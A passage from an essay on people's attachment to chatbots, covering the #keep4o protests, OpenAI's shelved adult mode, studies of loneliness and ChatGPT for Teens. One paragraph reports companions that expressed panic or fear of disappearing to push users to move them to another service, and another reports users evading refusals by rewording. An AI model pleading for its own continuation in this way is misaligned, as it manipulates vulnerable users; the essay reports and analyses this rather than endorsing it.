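Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into Wu's categories. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to OpenAI's actions. A post could count towards two reasons.

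| Reason | Share of posts giving any reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider public values, such as equal access | 25% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion chatbots supports interpreting the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of what the new model could no longer do. Wu's figures fit this only in part, since many posts were about the quality of the replies or the lack of a replacement. Grief is also compatible with good judgement, since a man who has lost an old friend may be right that nobody else gave him such useful advice.

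Protest is better evidence than a usage log that people endorse their use of a chatbot. Someone who writes a petition has thought about what she wants and is willing to defend it in public, which no one can infer from her opening an app each night. But dependence would also produce protest. A man who can't sleep without a pill will complain when the pharmacy stops stocking it, even if he wishes he had never started taking it.

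A user can also both endorse a chatbot and depend on it. One user in Lai's sample may have done both, crediting GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression and calling it "my everything".

Some of the protest may show neither. Lai found that 52% of posts with strongly coercive words such as "forced" also used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Grief and attachment were no more common in the posts with coercive words. Only 31 posts used such words, so the 52% figure is rough, but it is consistent with some people being mainly angry about having a choice taken away. People who feel that way may fight to keep something they would otherwise soon have stopped using.

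The hashtag #keep4o also attracted only people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. A subscriber who had been talking to it until two every morning and was relieved to see it go would have had no reason to post. A few people wrote a great deal. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and the accounts Wu studied averaged nearly ten posts each.

### How to tell them apart

The retirement took GPT-4o away from everyone still using it in ChatGPT at about the same time, so a researcher could ask those people several months later whether they would want it back. Distress at losing a habit should fade sooner than a considered judgement that the model was good for them. Fading would not be conclusive, since people also get used to losing things that were good for them, so it would help to ask what had replaced the conversations. If someone now sleeps better, sees more of his friends and is glad to be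 free of the model, that is strong evidence that he regrets at least some of his earlier use. If he has found no replacement and can still explain what the model did for him, he probably endorsed his use.

Someone who had repeatedly tried and failed to cut down before the removal is more likely to have been dependent in a way he didn't approve of. The same is true of someone who wanted the conversations more while enjoying them less, the pattern that Kirk and colleagues looked for in their trial.

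A blind comparison would test attached users' claim that nothing else was as good as GPT-4o. They could read replies from GPT-4o and a newer model without knowing which was which. If they reliably preferred GPT-4o's, they were responding to something in the replies. If they couldn't tell the difference, they were probably attached to the name and the shared history. Such an attachment would not be worthless, since people also prefer their own wedding ring to an identical one, but the result would suggest that a newer model could be just as useful to them.

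OpenAI can already see which subscribers went back to GPT-4o in August 2025 and how many of them later moved to a newer model before they had to. Those who switched over the autumn may have needed only time to adjust. Lai, Wu and Naito could not track these switches because they studied public posts.

### Adults in long relationships with chatbots

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed picture of attached adults in *Large Language Lovers*. The researchers, at the University of Toronto, surveyed people who had been in a close romantic or platonic relationship with a general-purpose chatbot for at least two months. They recruited mainly from online communities for people with AI companions, and kept 43 of the 502 responses after removing spam and poor-quality answers. They also interviewed 13 people and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about AI partners.

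Of the 43, 93% had used ChatGPT for the relationship, which had lasted ten months on average. Only 23% had begun using AI with a relationship in mind, and none of the 13 interviewees had set out to form a romantic one. Several had first used AI for job applications or creative writing.

The interviewees were very satisfied with their companions. They averaged 18.0 out of 21 on four questions adapted from a scale for human couples, and the lowest score was 13. They described feeling less lonely, getting help with trauma and having a place to talk without being judged. Five had human partners. One man said his wife liked how happy the companion made him, while a woman's husband had once asked her to stop.

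These answers are evidence against assuming that an adult who loves a chatbot must secretly regret it, but they are little help in estimating how many do. People who regret such a relationship are unlikely to stay in a community devoted to it, and Lee and colleagues do not present their survey as representative. The questions also did not cover regret about particular evenings, which a satisfied person can still have.

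The survey also asked who influenced the relationship, and these adults felt largely in charge. On average they ranked themselves first, then the companion, then the company that ran it, all ahead of online communities and the rest of society. The difference between their own influence and the company's was statistically significant, but the difference between the companion's and the company's was not.

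That influence was most obvious when the company changed something. Some people in the survey said the safety restrictions they met after GPT-5 arrived had censored or silenced their companions. A few liked the new model, including one who found the companion no longer "mindlessly sycophantic". Many others looked for workarounds, such as repeating familiar phrases to bring back the old personality. One used "glow" instead of "love" to avoid triggering a refusal, and several copied their companion's instructions and memories to another company's chatbot.

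Such persistence is as ambiguous as protest, because people go to great lengths both for what they value and for what they can't give up. Some companions also pressured users by expressing panic or a fear of disappearing, and many encouraged the move to another service. When someone moves a companion because it begged her to, a developer can infer less from her effort about what she approves of, much as when someone keeps chatting after a manipulative reply to her goodbye.

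The workarounds show that restricting adults may change which chatbot they talk to more than how much they talk. Interviewees who disliked ChatGPT's limits praised Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, for having fewer. A developer that restricts adults who are attached to its chatbot, for their own good, has to consider what they would use instead.

### The promise of an adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and would allow erotica for those who had verified their age. The post surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had introduced its council on wellbeing and AI hours before the post.

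The council's eight members were researchers and other experts. When OpenAI briefed them on the plan in January 2026, they reportedly opposed it unanimously. They warned that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent in an unhealthy way, and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

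OpenAI then postponed the launch of adult mode several times. In early March it said it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later that month it put the plan on hold indefinitely, telling the Financial Times that it first wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Some employees had doubted that the product suited OpenAI's mission, and investors had worried about the company's reputation. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date, though OpenAI had not cancelled it.

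### Two different objections

The council's two warnings need different answers. The warning about minors concerns people who are not supposed to have access at all. It was serious, because OpenAI's age prediction had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, but it gives no reason to think that adults choose badly. Adults who have to prove their age, or wait until the checks improve, are inconvenienced to protect children, and Mill allowed limits on people's freedom to prevent harm to others.

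If the age check were perfect, the only remaining objection would be that adults might themselves become dependent, and that objection is paternalistic. Staff reportedly raised similar concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. A soft paternalist would ask whether people who chose the feature understood these risks and could stop. Feinberg would set a higher standard for both where the possible harm is suicide than where it is lost sleep. This could justify a clear warning, or withholding the feature from someone who is plainly in crisis, but it is much harder to justify refusing every informed adult on the same grounds.

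The objection also applies to some uses far more than to others. A woman who asks for an erotic short story, reads it and closes the app is doing roughly what she could do with a paperback. The council's fear of dependence mostly concerns users like a man whose chatbot plays his lover every night, remembers what he said the day before and tells him that it missed him. OpenAI could allow erotic stories but not romantic role-play of this kind, or ask adults to opt in to each separately.

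There is little evidence yet on whether adding sex to a chatbot makes people more dependent on it. The trial of warmer chatbots by Kirk and colleagues can't answer this question because its conversations covered only personal matters and politics. OpenAI's wish to do research first is therefore reasonable. The research would be more useful if researchers asked people whether they regretted their use, since a study that measured only attachment would classify the happiest users in Toronto's survey as harmed.

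Respect for adults was probably never OpenAI's only motive. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had also suggested erotica would increase growth and revenue. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and an adult who wants the feature may not care why the company offers it. But a company that invokes autonomy when adults want more of its product should, to be consistent, also help adults who want to use it less.

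### Protections that adults don't get

Adults who want to use chatbots less can object that developers don't offer them the protections they give teenagers. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI began introducing a stricter version of ChatGPT for teenagers, which blocks romantic conversations and may not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, reported that OpenAI would try to enrol young users automatically. The same day the technology writer Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, asked why adults were not getting it too. Elgan concludes that OpenAI knows which features cause attachment and overuse, and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable.

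The evidence doesn't fully support the argument about motive. A cinema can keep children out of a horror film without admitting that the film harms adults. OpenAI also had a reason besides profit to be careful about making its chatbot less warm for every adult, because many adults had protested when it seemed to do that in August 2025. If it had blocked romance for everyone, the people in the Toronto survey would have lost something they valued, and most of them would probably have called the block paternalistic.

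Elgan is more convincing in saying that adults could benefit from the same protections. A bedtime limit or a chatbot that never claims to miss anyone could also be useful to adults, and the tired user might want both. According to Elgan, OpenAI places people in the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. An adult who wanted all the protections might therefore have to pretend to be 16, and he would then also lose things he wanted to keep.

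The complaint is strongest as a request for an optional limit. Offering an adult a limit he can decline takes nothing away from anyone else, so it can be justified without claiming that adults in general choose badly.

### Choices and warnings for both kinds of adult

OpenAI could serve both adults who are glad of their use and those who regret it by letting each decide in advance. It could offer adults the protections it built for teenagers as separate settings, so that someone could stop the chatbot from claiming feelings without also giving up frank conversations. Anthropic already lets adults set their own quiet hours on Claude. Adult mode could also require a decision in advance, staying off until an adult asks for it and starting only the next day, so that nobody turns it on for the first time late at night and regrets it the next morning.

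These options miss adults who don't think they have a problem. That is a drawback, but reaching them would mean overruling competent adults who have given no sign of wanting help, as Chinese companies did when they withdrew personas from everyone.

Advance notice helps with changes that a company can't make optional. GPT-4o's users had almost no notice in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep the model inside their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks after everyone else had lost it. A person who has relied on the model through a depression may need that extra time at least as much as a firm that has to adjust its procedures.

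Programmers kept some access for longer still, because OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4o through its API, the service that lets other software use its models. Wu notes that the most recent version from ChatGPT disappeared from the API on 17 February. An earlier version remained, but talking to it required some technical skill.

Naito recommends gradual changes, clear dates and a short period when both the old and new models are available. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. An attached user could use the overlap to say goodbye or save what mattered to her. A user who wanted to stop could treat the old model's end date as a deadline, which is easier than quitting alone with no set date.

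Long notice prolongs use that some people regret and keeps engineers busy with an old model. It is also unsuitable when a model is doing serious harm. OpenAI was right to withdraw the overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without first consulting the people who enjoyed the flattery. Naito warns that attachment can make such corrections harder, because a company that fears a backlash may keep a flawed model for too long.

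Notice should also cover changes that users can't easily see. The people Lee and colleagues studied criticised the lack of transparency about updates, which made them feel their concerns were unimportant. OpenAI did announce the switching in advance. On 2 September 2025, Wu notes, it said it could send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, whichever one the user had first selected. But a subscriber can easily miss a general announcement. A message in the chat when the switch happens would let him decide whether to keep talking about his divorce.

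## Lonely and emotionally dependent users

A widow whom nobody visits talks to her companion chatbot for two hours every evening. A divorced man does the same, but his sister phones most evenings and he doesn't answer. Both are lonely, and their usage logs would look much alike. If the chatbot disappeared, he might start answering his sister's calls, but the widow might have nobody to talk to.

Heavy chatbot use may harm lonely people more than others, because it can displace the few relationships they have. But they may also lose more than others if a developer limits their chatbot use, because they have fewer alternatives.

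### What the trials found

There is some evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative farewells, and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. It helped more than activities such as watching YouTube videos, according to Peak of Trending's *AI Companions Are Filling a Real Void* (2026). Talking to the companion seemed to help mainly because people felt heard.

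Because the researchers compared the chatbot with other ways of passing the time, the relief probably came from the conversation and not just from having something to do. But someone can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the year, for instance if he stays home to chat instead of going to an evening class where he would have made friends.

Trials lasting several weeks have found less benefit and less harm than supporters or critics of chatbots might expect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or to a control condition. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to people's social health or relationships. Random assignment makes this a causal test, but a trial of this size could miss a modest effect.

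Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted more social connection were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like. People who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. Lonelier people were no more likely than others to see it as human-like, so a developer that used loneliness to predict who would respond most strongly to a companion chatbot might pick the wrong people.

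*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

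Only the comparison between the assigned groups can show cause and effect. The heavy users chose to chat for longer, and a failing marriage, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT. The trial also can't show how people would have felt without a chatbot, because everyone in it had one. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmer chatbots made people more attached without measurably changing how lonely they were.

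### A growing preference for talking to AI

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial also said, at the start and end, whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how their answers changed.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fell by 10.3% | Rose by 11.6% |
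| Open-ended | Fell by 5.4% | Rose by 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Participants had been asked to talk for only about five minutes a day with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had instructed to act as a companion. Shi and colleagues explain the shift as path dependence, in which earlier choices influence later ones. Someone who confides in a colleague and gets a kind reply is more likely to confide in that colleague again, and may confide less in others. The effect could be stronger with ChatGPT, which is available at any hour and has no bad moods.

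Topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations plausibly caused the shift. However, Shi and colleagues don't report a significance test for the differences between the groups, and people's stated preferences may not match whom they call. The change could also be reasonable. A man who had assumed a chatbot would be useless for talking about his divorce may have found that it helped.

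The shift would matter most for the divorced man if each good evening with the chatbot made him a little less likely to answer his sister. He might never regret any particular evening, because no single one would end his relationship with her. A developer that discounted only the sessions he regretted would then miss the harm.

### Companionship and well-being

The most detailed evidence on people who already use companions comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. The study surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chat histories containing 464,687 messages. It measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging.

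About 12% of respondents said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots, though 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48 after adjusting for how intensively they used chatbots and for several personal characteristics.

In the same calculation, being single had a coefficient of −0.47, which wouldn't justify a developer in overruling single people. All the factors together explained only about 14% of the variation in well-being, so you can tell little about how a particular person is doing from the fact that they use a chatbot for company.

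Zhang and colleagues also found that companionship users compared worse with other users when both used chatbots more intensively. Their coefficients suggest that this was not because heavier use went with lower well-being among companionship users. The table shows how well-being changed with each unit of intensity or self-disclosure. The figures for companionship users can be calculated by adding the interaction terms to the figures for other users.

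| | Mainly want companionship | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| More self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

The gap in well-being between companionship users and other users was wider at higher intensity of use, mainly because more intensive use went with higher well-being among the other users. Heavy companionship users had almost the same well-being as light ones, though that estimate is imprecise.

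"Intensive use" also covers more than time spent. In the supplement, Zhang and colleagues list the seven questions used to measure it, including whether people are proud of using chatbots and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Answers to the question about losing chatbots averaged 5.01 out of 7, but that question doesn't measure regret about having used them.

Self-disclosure looks more worrying, since companionship users who confided more had lower well-being, but they may have confided more because they were already unhappy. In the donated chats, conversations with high self-disclosure often concerned emotional distress (60.8%) or suicidal thoughts (18.0%), which the chatbot need not have caused. Both patterns also appeared only when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose, and not when they classified them by how they described the relationship.

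In the survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. But companionship use was linked to lower well-being about as strongly for them as for people with more close relationships. These data therefore give no sign that companionship use harms or benefits isolated people more than others.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the study, suggesting in its headline that the chatbots cause the harm. A one-time survey can't establish this, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because low well-being may lead people to seek AI companions.

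Studies that follow people over time suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each increase the other. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which seemed to make them lonelier later. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that also found links in both directions. Knowing which came first makes a causal explanation more plausible, but something else, such as a worsening illness, could still cause both.

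*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) gives a reason to be careful with averages. The researchers surveyed 404 adults who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Neither frequency of use nor session length directly predicted loneliness after they controlled for factors such as personality, social network size and problematic use.

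Liu and colleagues then sorted these users into seven profiles. Among people with similar patterns of use, some gained social confidence while others risked becoming more isolated. The researchers chose seven partly because it made the results easier to interpret, and partly for statistical fit, so the profiles are not naturally distinct types of user. But the survey supports treating the widow and the divorced man differently, even though they spend the same amount of time chatting.

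### Attachment, dependence and addiction

Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis, though people often call users like these addicted. The diagnostic manuals do include gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's manual also includes gaming disorder, as *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* explains. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

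Part of the problem is how researchers measure dependence. Many adapt questionnaires about phone or social media addiction, which may include a question about feeling uneasy when the product is unavailable. The widow might well say yes, but she might also have felt uneasy when her husband was away, and people would not have considered that an addiction.

*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviews 51 peer-reviewed papers and argues that attachment differs from dependence. Attachment is emotional closeness, which may include taking comfort in the chatbot, confiding in it and missing it. Yan reserves "dependence" for people who have trouble controlling their use or whose use interferes with their lives. By that definition, the widow is attached but not necessarily dependent, however many hours she spends chatting.

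Only 22 of the 51 papers reported original evidence about people's use and its correlates or effects. Yan judged that 16 of these gave weak evidence about causation, six gave moderate evidence, and none supported a firm causal model. Yan selected and graded the papers alone and did not keep full records of the search, so another reviewer might grade some of them differently. But most were surveys taken at one point in time, which limits what any reviewer could conclude from them.

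Even the word "attachment" may be too strong. In classic research on human relationships, an attachment figure comforts a person in distress and serves as a secure base from which that person can explore the world. *Human-AI attachment* describes a dispute over whether researchers should use the word for chatbots only when they meet both standards. If talking to the chatbot gives the widow the confidence to join a choir, it is working as a secure base. But if the divorced man uses it to avoid his sister, it may comfort him without being a secure base.

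People can have a serious problem without a diagnosis. The Brighter Side's *How AI chatbots keep you coming back for more* describes people who felt anxious when they tried to stop, thought about chatbots constantly and saw their work, studies and relationships suffer. One reported chest pain when not chatting. These personal accounts can't show how common such problems are, but they describe a loss of control that hours of use alone would not reveal.

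### Whether vulnerability justifies overruling someone

Suppose that heavy companion use does make lonely people worse off on average. It still would not follow that a developer may overrule them.

Loneliness does not make people unable to decide for themselves. A lonely widow can manage her money, vote and refuse an operation, and her doctor would need much more than loneliness to question her competence. Wanting company is a good reason to talk to something that provides it, just as hunger is a good reason to eat. Feinberg thought that factors such as manipulation, ignorance and exhaustion made a choice less voluntary, but her loneliness does not by itself mean that any of these factors is present.

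Averages are also a poor guide to who regrets their use. Suppose that 200 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely users regret most of their use, compared with 20% of the others. If the developer limited all the lonely users, 120 of the 200 people it restricted would not have this regret, and 160 of the 240 people who do would get no help because they are not lonely.

To apply such a rule, a developer would have to find out which users are lonely. It could ask them, but they might not answer honestly if the answer led to a restriction. Otherwise it would have to infer loneliness from what they say in private, often to a chatbot they chose because it seemed not to judge them. If confiding in the chatbot led to limits, the people with the most to confide might stop.

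Such profiling could also single out groups who already face stigma. In the Character.AI survey, non-binary people were more likely than others to use chatbots mainly for companionship. A system that treated companionship as a warning sign would therefore flag them more often, even if it never recorded anyone's gender. A message telling someone that they show signs of dependence could humiliate them, particularly if it was wrong.

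Defenders of stronger measures can reply that some people have lost control of their use. Suppose that every Sunday the divorced man promises himself he'll call his sister and sets a limit on his chatbot use, but cancels the limit by Monday night. His failed attempts to stop are much better evidence of lost control than his loneliness is. They would justify offering him a lock that he can't cancel at midnight, and perhaps asking him directly whether he wants help. They would count just as much if he were happily married, so the developer doesn't need to know that he is lonely.

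Another reply is that people with no alternatives are easy to exploit. The only pharmacy in a village can charge high prices because its customers have nowhere else to go, and their willingness to pay doesn't make the prices fair. But the remedy is to limit the pharmacy's prices, not to stop people from buying medicine. Likewise, the widow's lack of alternatives is a strong reason to forbid her chatbot from pleading with her to stay or making her feel guilty for leaving, but a weak reason to take the chatbot away.

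She may also be content with the chatbot only because she has given up hope of anything better, in which case her approval is partly an adaptive preference. But removing the chatbot would take away one of her options without giving her the ones she lacks.

If someone tells a chatbot that he is planning to kill himself, the danger justifies a much stronger response than staying up late to chat would, whether or not he regrets the conversation. But ending the conversation could be the worst thing to do if he has told nobody else.

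In November 2025, Stanford and Anthropic held a workshop for researchers, campaigners and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. Linthicum (2026) reports in *AI Companions* that participants disagreed about how much emotional intimacy a companion should be allowed to foster, and about when protecting adults becomes paternalism. The resulting report treats the overall effect of companions on people as an open question.

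### Taking a companion away

Several companies have removed a companion or changed its personality with little warning. When the companion app Replika stopped allowing erotic role-play, some users reacted with grief, anger and something like withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* argues that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, and that it may also be a consumer protection issue. If so, users' distress doesn't prove that they were addicted or that the company was right to remove the product.

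The same paper warns that suddenly removing a chatbot may be especially dangerous in rare cases, such as when a user has a delusional attachment to it. A developer would also have the strongest reason to stop these users from continuing as before. They need a clinician's help while their use changes, and a company doesn't provide that by closing their accounts.

Evidence about the effects of removing companions is limited. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, found associations between changes to companions, people's earlier vulnerabilities and their distress, but nothing that established cause and effect. Experiments would be difficult to run ethically. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* points out that even people who receive a companion for a study may grieve when the study ends.

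In a trial by Zhao and colleagues, a break from AI made people slightly less lonely. The trial is a poor guide to the effects of permanent removal, because the participants had volunteered and knew they could use AI again afterwards.

### Changing it gradually

A gradual change gives people time to find something else, but it has to be predictable. According to Harvard D3, De Freitas suggests that an unhealthy attachment may develop when a companion responds inconsistently. A chatbot that became colder whenever a classifier predicted regret, and warm again the next night, might therefore make some people more anxious and attached. It would be safer for developers to tell users what will change and when.

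For the divorced man, that might mean a chatbot that stops ten minutes earlier each week, on a schedule he has chosen. The widow may not need to cut down.

Shi and colleagues propose several measures that would apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. They argue that people often come to emotional support by accident. Someone may ask for help with a tense email, for instance, and end up talking about how unhappy she is at work. In a survey they cite, about a quarter of American users say they have turned to AI for emotional support, so rules that covered only companion apps would miss many of them.

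Their most useful proposal is that developers ignore measures of engagement, such as session length and return visits, in any conversation about someone's distress. A developer would have to recognise these conversations, but it would not have to label anyone as lonely or keep a record of who is. The widow could still talk for as long as she liked, and the chatbot would be less likely to push her to keep talking. The developer would need another way to tell good support from bad, such as having clinicians review conversations or asking people a week later whether the conversation had helped.

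Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to tell users when a conversation has moved from a task to emotional support. That might help someone who hadn't noticed. But a badly timed notice could make a person who has just started to cry feel that she has done something wrong.

They also propose limiting what a chatbot remembers between emotional conversations, which has a bigger drawback. Memory can deepen attachment, but it also spares the widow from explaining every evening that her husband has died. A developer could let her decide what the chatbot remembers and make those memories easy to delete.

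### Links to other people

Shi and colleagues also want chatbots to regularly encourage people to share their worries with a friend, a relative or a professional. This suits the divorced man, whose sister is already trying to reach him. The chatbot could ask whether he has told her this, or help him work out how to begin. The Brighter Side reports that emotionally attached users who were trying to cut down did better when they put effort into real relationships, although people who were already recovering may have found that effort easier.

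A prompt to call a friend would remind the widow every night that she has none. The Stanford report favours companions that serve as practice for human relationships rather than replace them, but practice is of little use to someone who never gets to meet anyone. She would need something more specific, such as the number of a local befriending service or the time of a lunch club that offers transport. Some of these services may have waiting lists, and some people are too ill to go out, so a chatbot may remain the best company available for part of the week.

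Doctors and local services can do more for these users than a developer can. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* (2025) reports a call for clinicians to ask patients about compulsive use and emotional attachment to chatbots, and to build on methods already known to reduce isolation. A doctor can find out whether the widow is lonely because she is depressed, because she is going deaf or because the bus no longer stops near her house. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a chatbot company would have trouble telling from her logs which one applies.

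If she joins the lunch club, she may still talk to her companion chatbot for two hours every night. A developer that judged success by whether lonely people used the chatbot less would conclude that nothing had improved.

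## Children and teenagers

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argues that nobody may compel adults "in the maturity of their faculties" for their own good. He excludes children and everyone else below the legal age of adulthood. He says that people who still need others to take care of them must also be protected from their own actions. On this view, a father needs no special justification for taking away his nine-year-old's phone at bedtime.

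Mill wanted to leave adults alone partly because they know their own feelings and circumstances best. This is much less true of a nine-year-old, who may not connect her bad mood at school with staying up until eleven talking to a chatbot. Mill's other main reason was that people improve their judgement by using it. That applies to children at least as much as to adults, but parents can let a child practise on choices where a mistake does little harm. Mill also thought that society has less excuse for controlling adults because it has had their whole childhood to prepare them for rational conduct.

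Mill's exception for children is easy to abuse. He extended it to entire peoples he considered backward, so a company that wants to call a group of users immature should have to give evidence that they are.

Joel Feinberg also argued that children have what he called a right to an open future. A child can't yet choose a career or a way of life, but adults can wrong her now by closing off choices she would have had later. Interfering with a child can therefore protect her autonomy as well as limit it. Common Sense Media makes a similar argument about chatbots. Teenagers are learning to tolerate disagreement and risk disappointment, and a companion that is always warm and never tired or busy gives them little practice. A girl who spends every evening with such a companion from the age of 12 might not regret any of those evenings, but she may reach 18 without having learned how to make up after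 a quarrel.

### Between 13 and 17

These arguments weaken as a teenager's judgement improves, which happens unevenly. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and colleagues found in 2009 that teenagers reason about as well as adults by around 16, but their impulse control and resistance to peer pressure keep developing into adulthood.

Suppose a 16-year-old girl decides on Sunday afternoon that her chatbot should close at eleven on school nights. She is calm and has time to think, so there is little reason to trust her decision less than an adult's. At eleven on Tuesday night, in the middle of a conversation about a boy she likes, she may find it much harder to stick to the limit. This is a good reason for developers to let her choose the limit and to make it difficult to cancel late at night. A 13-year-old may need to choose the limit with a parent.

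Developers could do more to distinguish between younger and older teenagers. Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and found no meaningful difference in language, complexity or the topics discussed. A 17-year-old therefore gets the same protections as a 13-year-old, and loses them at 18. China's rules at least also require parental consent for children under 14.

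### A self that is still forming

A teenager's later regret is a questionable test of whether a conversation was good for them, because they may be judging it by values they didn't have at the time. Suppose a boy of 13 spends his evenings inventing a kingdom with a chatbot. At 17 he finds this so embarrassing that he deletes every chat. At 30 he writes novels and wishes he had kept the chats. The developer would discount those evenings if it asked him at 17 but not if it asked him at 30. Neither answer shows that he made a mistake at 13, when he was doing what many 13-year-olds enjoy.

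A chatbot may also help shape the preferences by which a young user later judges it. A 17-year-old who has spent years with a chatbot that always agreed with him might find other people tiresome and be glad he avoided them. Adults' preferences can adapt in this way too, but an adult usually has earlier friendships to compare with the chatbot.

A teenager's regret is still useful evidence over short periods. If he is tired at breakfast and wishes he had stopped using the chatbot at ten the night before, his values haven't changed overnight. Over several years they may change, so a developer or parent would learn more by asking what he can still do: whether he sleeps enough, keeps up at school, has friends he can argue with, and can stop using the chatbot when he wants to.

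### What ChatGPT for Teens changes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, after criticism and legal complaints that ChatGPT had driven some users to suicide (CNA, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure*, 2026). It is a set of instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI turns on for teenagers' accounts, not a separate model.

OpenAI automatically enrols teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens based on their stated or estimated age (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The estimate, called age prediction, draws on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and what they talk about.

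The rules for this version of ChatGPT prohibit it from engaging in romance, seeming to be conscious or to have feelings, and making teenagers emotionally dependent on it. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that the model should not claim to be a teenager's friend.

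The ban on implying that the chatbot has feelings is easy to justify, because a chatbot that claims to miss a child may mislead her about what she is talking to. The ban takes away little that she needs, since she can still ask for help with a quarrel or talk about being lonely. The ban on role-play takes away more. A boy of 17 rehearsing a fight scene for a school play might want ChatGPT to act the other part, and a rule that covers non-graphic violence stops him as well as the people it is meant for.

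OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's, set Quiet Hours, manage some other settings and receive alerts in certain high-risk situations. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, since September, eating disorders. But the teenager chooses whether to link the accounts and can unlink them at any time. Without a linked parent, she still gets the teenage version, but nobody receives alerts and she has to set any Quiet Hours herself.

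### What the testers found

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the tests after the launch, between 25 August and 28 September. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. Before scoring the replies, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a referral to help. The table shows how ChatGPT replied to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

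| The reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Suggested a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

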